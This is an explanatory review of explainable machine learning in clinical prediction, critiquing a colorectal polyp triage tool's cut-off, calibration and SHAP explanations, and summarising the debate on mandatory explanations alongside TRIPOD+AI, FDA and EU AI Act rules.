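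A trial can test whether clinicians use an explanation's content or are simply reassured by having one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers created faulty explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features, and did not tell the doctors. If doctors respond the same way to faulty and genuine explanations, they are not using the content. The planned outcome combined the accuracy of the insulin dose with the doctor's confidence. Reporting the two separately would be more useful, because explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

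### A triage tool for colorectal polyps

*Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a screening team might receive. Polyps are growths in the bowel, some of which can become cancerous. The researchers trained nine models, including all three kinds in the running example, to decide who in a Chinese screening programme should have a colonoscopy first. Everyone in the data had already been referred because of a questionnaire or stool test, so the tool is a second filter rather than a test for the general public.

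The team would receive a risk score, a cut-off, a ranking of features and charts explaining individual scores. XGBoost had the highest AUROC, 0.672, but Ye and colleagues preferred LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, because it found more cases. At a cut-off of 0.1395, LightGBM identified 106 of the 163 people with polyps in the validation data. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same data, so it may work less well on new people.

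SHAP ranked smoking, sex and family history of polyps highest. To illustrate individual explanations, the paper presents a "low-risk" person with a score of 0.143 and a "high-risk" person with a score of 0.178. Both scores are below the average of 0.198 but above the cut-off, so the tool would prioritise both people for colonoscopy. A clinician who saw only the charts and their labels could wrongly give the "low-risk" person low priority.

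Charts of single features need similarly careful reading. Ye and colleagues describe a threshold at age 50, below which the predicted risk was lower, but all their participants were aged 50 to 74. They also found that waist measurements above about 85 cm increasingly lowered the model's prediction, yet they interpret this threshold as supporting research that links larger waists to more polyps.

The scores may be far too low for the programme as a whole. Of the 18,914 people who completed a colonoscopy, 64% had polyps, compared with 20% of the 4,108 who remained after the study's exclusions. The exclusions removed 93% of people with polyps but only 52% of people without them. If the exclusions changed only the proportion of people with polyps, a score of 18% would correspond to a risk of about 61% among everyone who completed a colonoscopy.

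Ye and colleagues support their claim of good calibration partly with Brier scores below 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. If 20% of patients have the outcome, predicting a 20% risk for everyone would score 0.16, so 0.25 is an undemanding standard.

A screening team may conclude from this study that the models rank people who already have a referral somewhat better than chance, and that LightGBM relies heavily on smoking, sex and family history. The team still needs evidence from another population, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and a check of calibration in the people it would assess. It also needs to know whether the tool finds the most dangerous polyps, since the study did not separate polyp types. Ye and colleagues write that the individual charts build clinical trust and help overcome patients'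 reluctance, but they did not test the charts with clinicians or patients.

### Should explanations be compulsory?

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that developers should put validation before explanation. They held that "rigorous internal and external validation" is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explainability (quoted in Nicolson and colleagues). The experiment with biased models supports them, because explanations did little to protect clinicians from the models' errors. Testing the models on enough patients would have revealed their poor accuracy before any clinician used them.

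Others see a practical need for explanations. In Alattal and colleagues' workshops, regulators wanted feature rankings to compare models and check them against clinical knowledge, and they preferred simpler models when performance was comparable. Clinicians cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval than about technical details, but they wanted to know which clinical factors a tool used. The clinicians found LIME charts too slow to interpret in a busy clinic, although the data scientists had thought the charts simple.

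The ethical and legal arguments for requiring explanations are that doctors cannot exercise due diligence, and patients cannot give informed consent, if nobody can explain a recommendation. Critics reply that doctors already use clinical guidelines without retracing all the evidence behind them, and diagnose some conditions whose causes are unknown. They add that a doctor can weigh an unexplained score against other evidence rather than base the decision on it alone.

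This reply is weaker for mass screening. More than 276,000 people enrolled in the programme that supplied the polyp data, and no doctor could review every score in detail. If a tool's cut-off effectively decides who waits, patients have a stronger claim to know the reason. A sufficient reason or a contrastive explanation might serve them better than a SHAP chart, because both concern the decision itself, but neither would make up for missing validation.

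### Reporting standards and regulation

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting prediction models, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging their risk of bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, both focus on complete reporting and sound methods rather than on how to produce and check explanations. Researchers following TRIPOD+AI should report discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, justify their choice of model, address fairness and explain any resampling or recalibration. The resampling item matters for the polyp tool because Ye and colleagues added synthetic cases until half of the training cases had polyps.

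In addition to the two standards, Zhang and colleagues propose their own checks, including a review of both local and global explanations and a stability test with, for example, 1,000 bootstrap samples. These checks do not include an experiment on clinicians' decisions.

In the United States, the law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images or gives its recommendations directly to patients cannot qualify. This condition for exemption does not require every regulated device to come with feature attributions.

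The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats medical software as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment under the EU's device rules. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override its output. The Act does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. It separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for listed uses. These include the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. The duties take effect in stages, so which ones apply depends on the date as well as the software's category.
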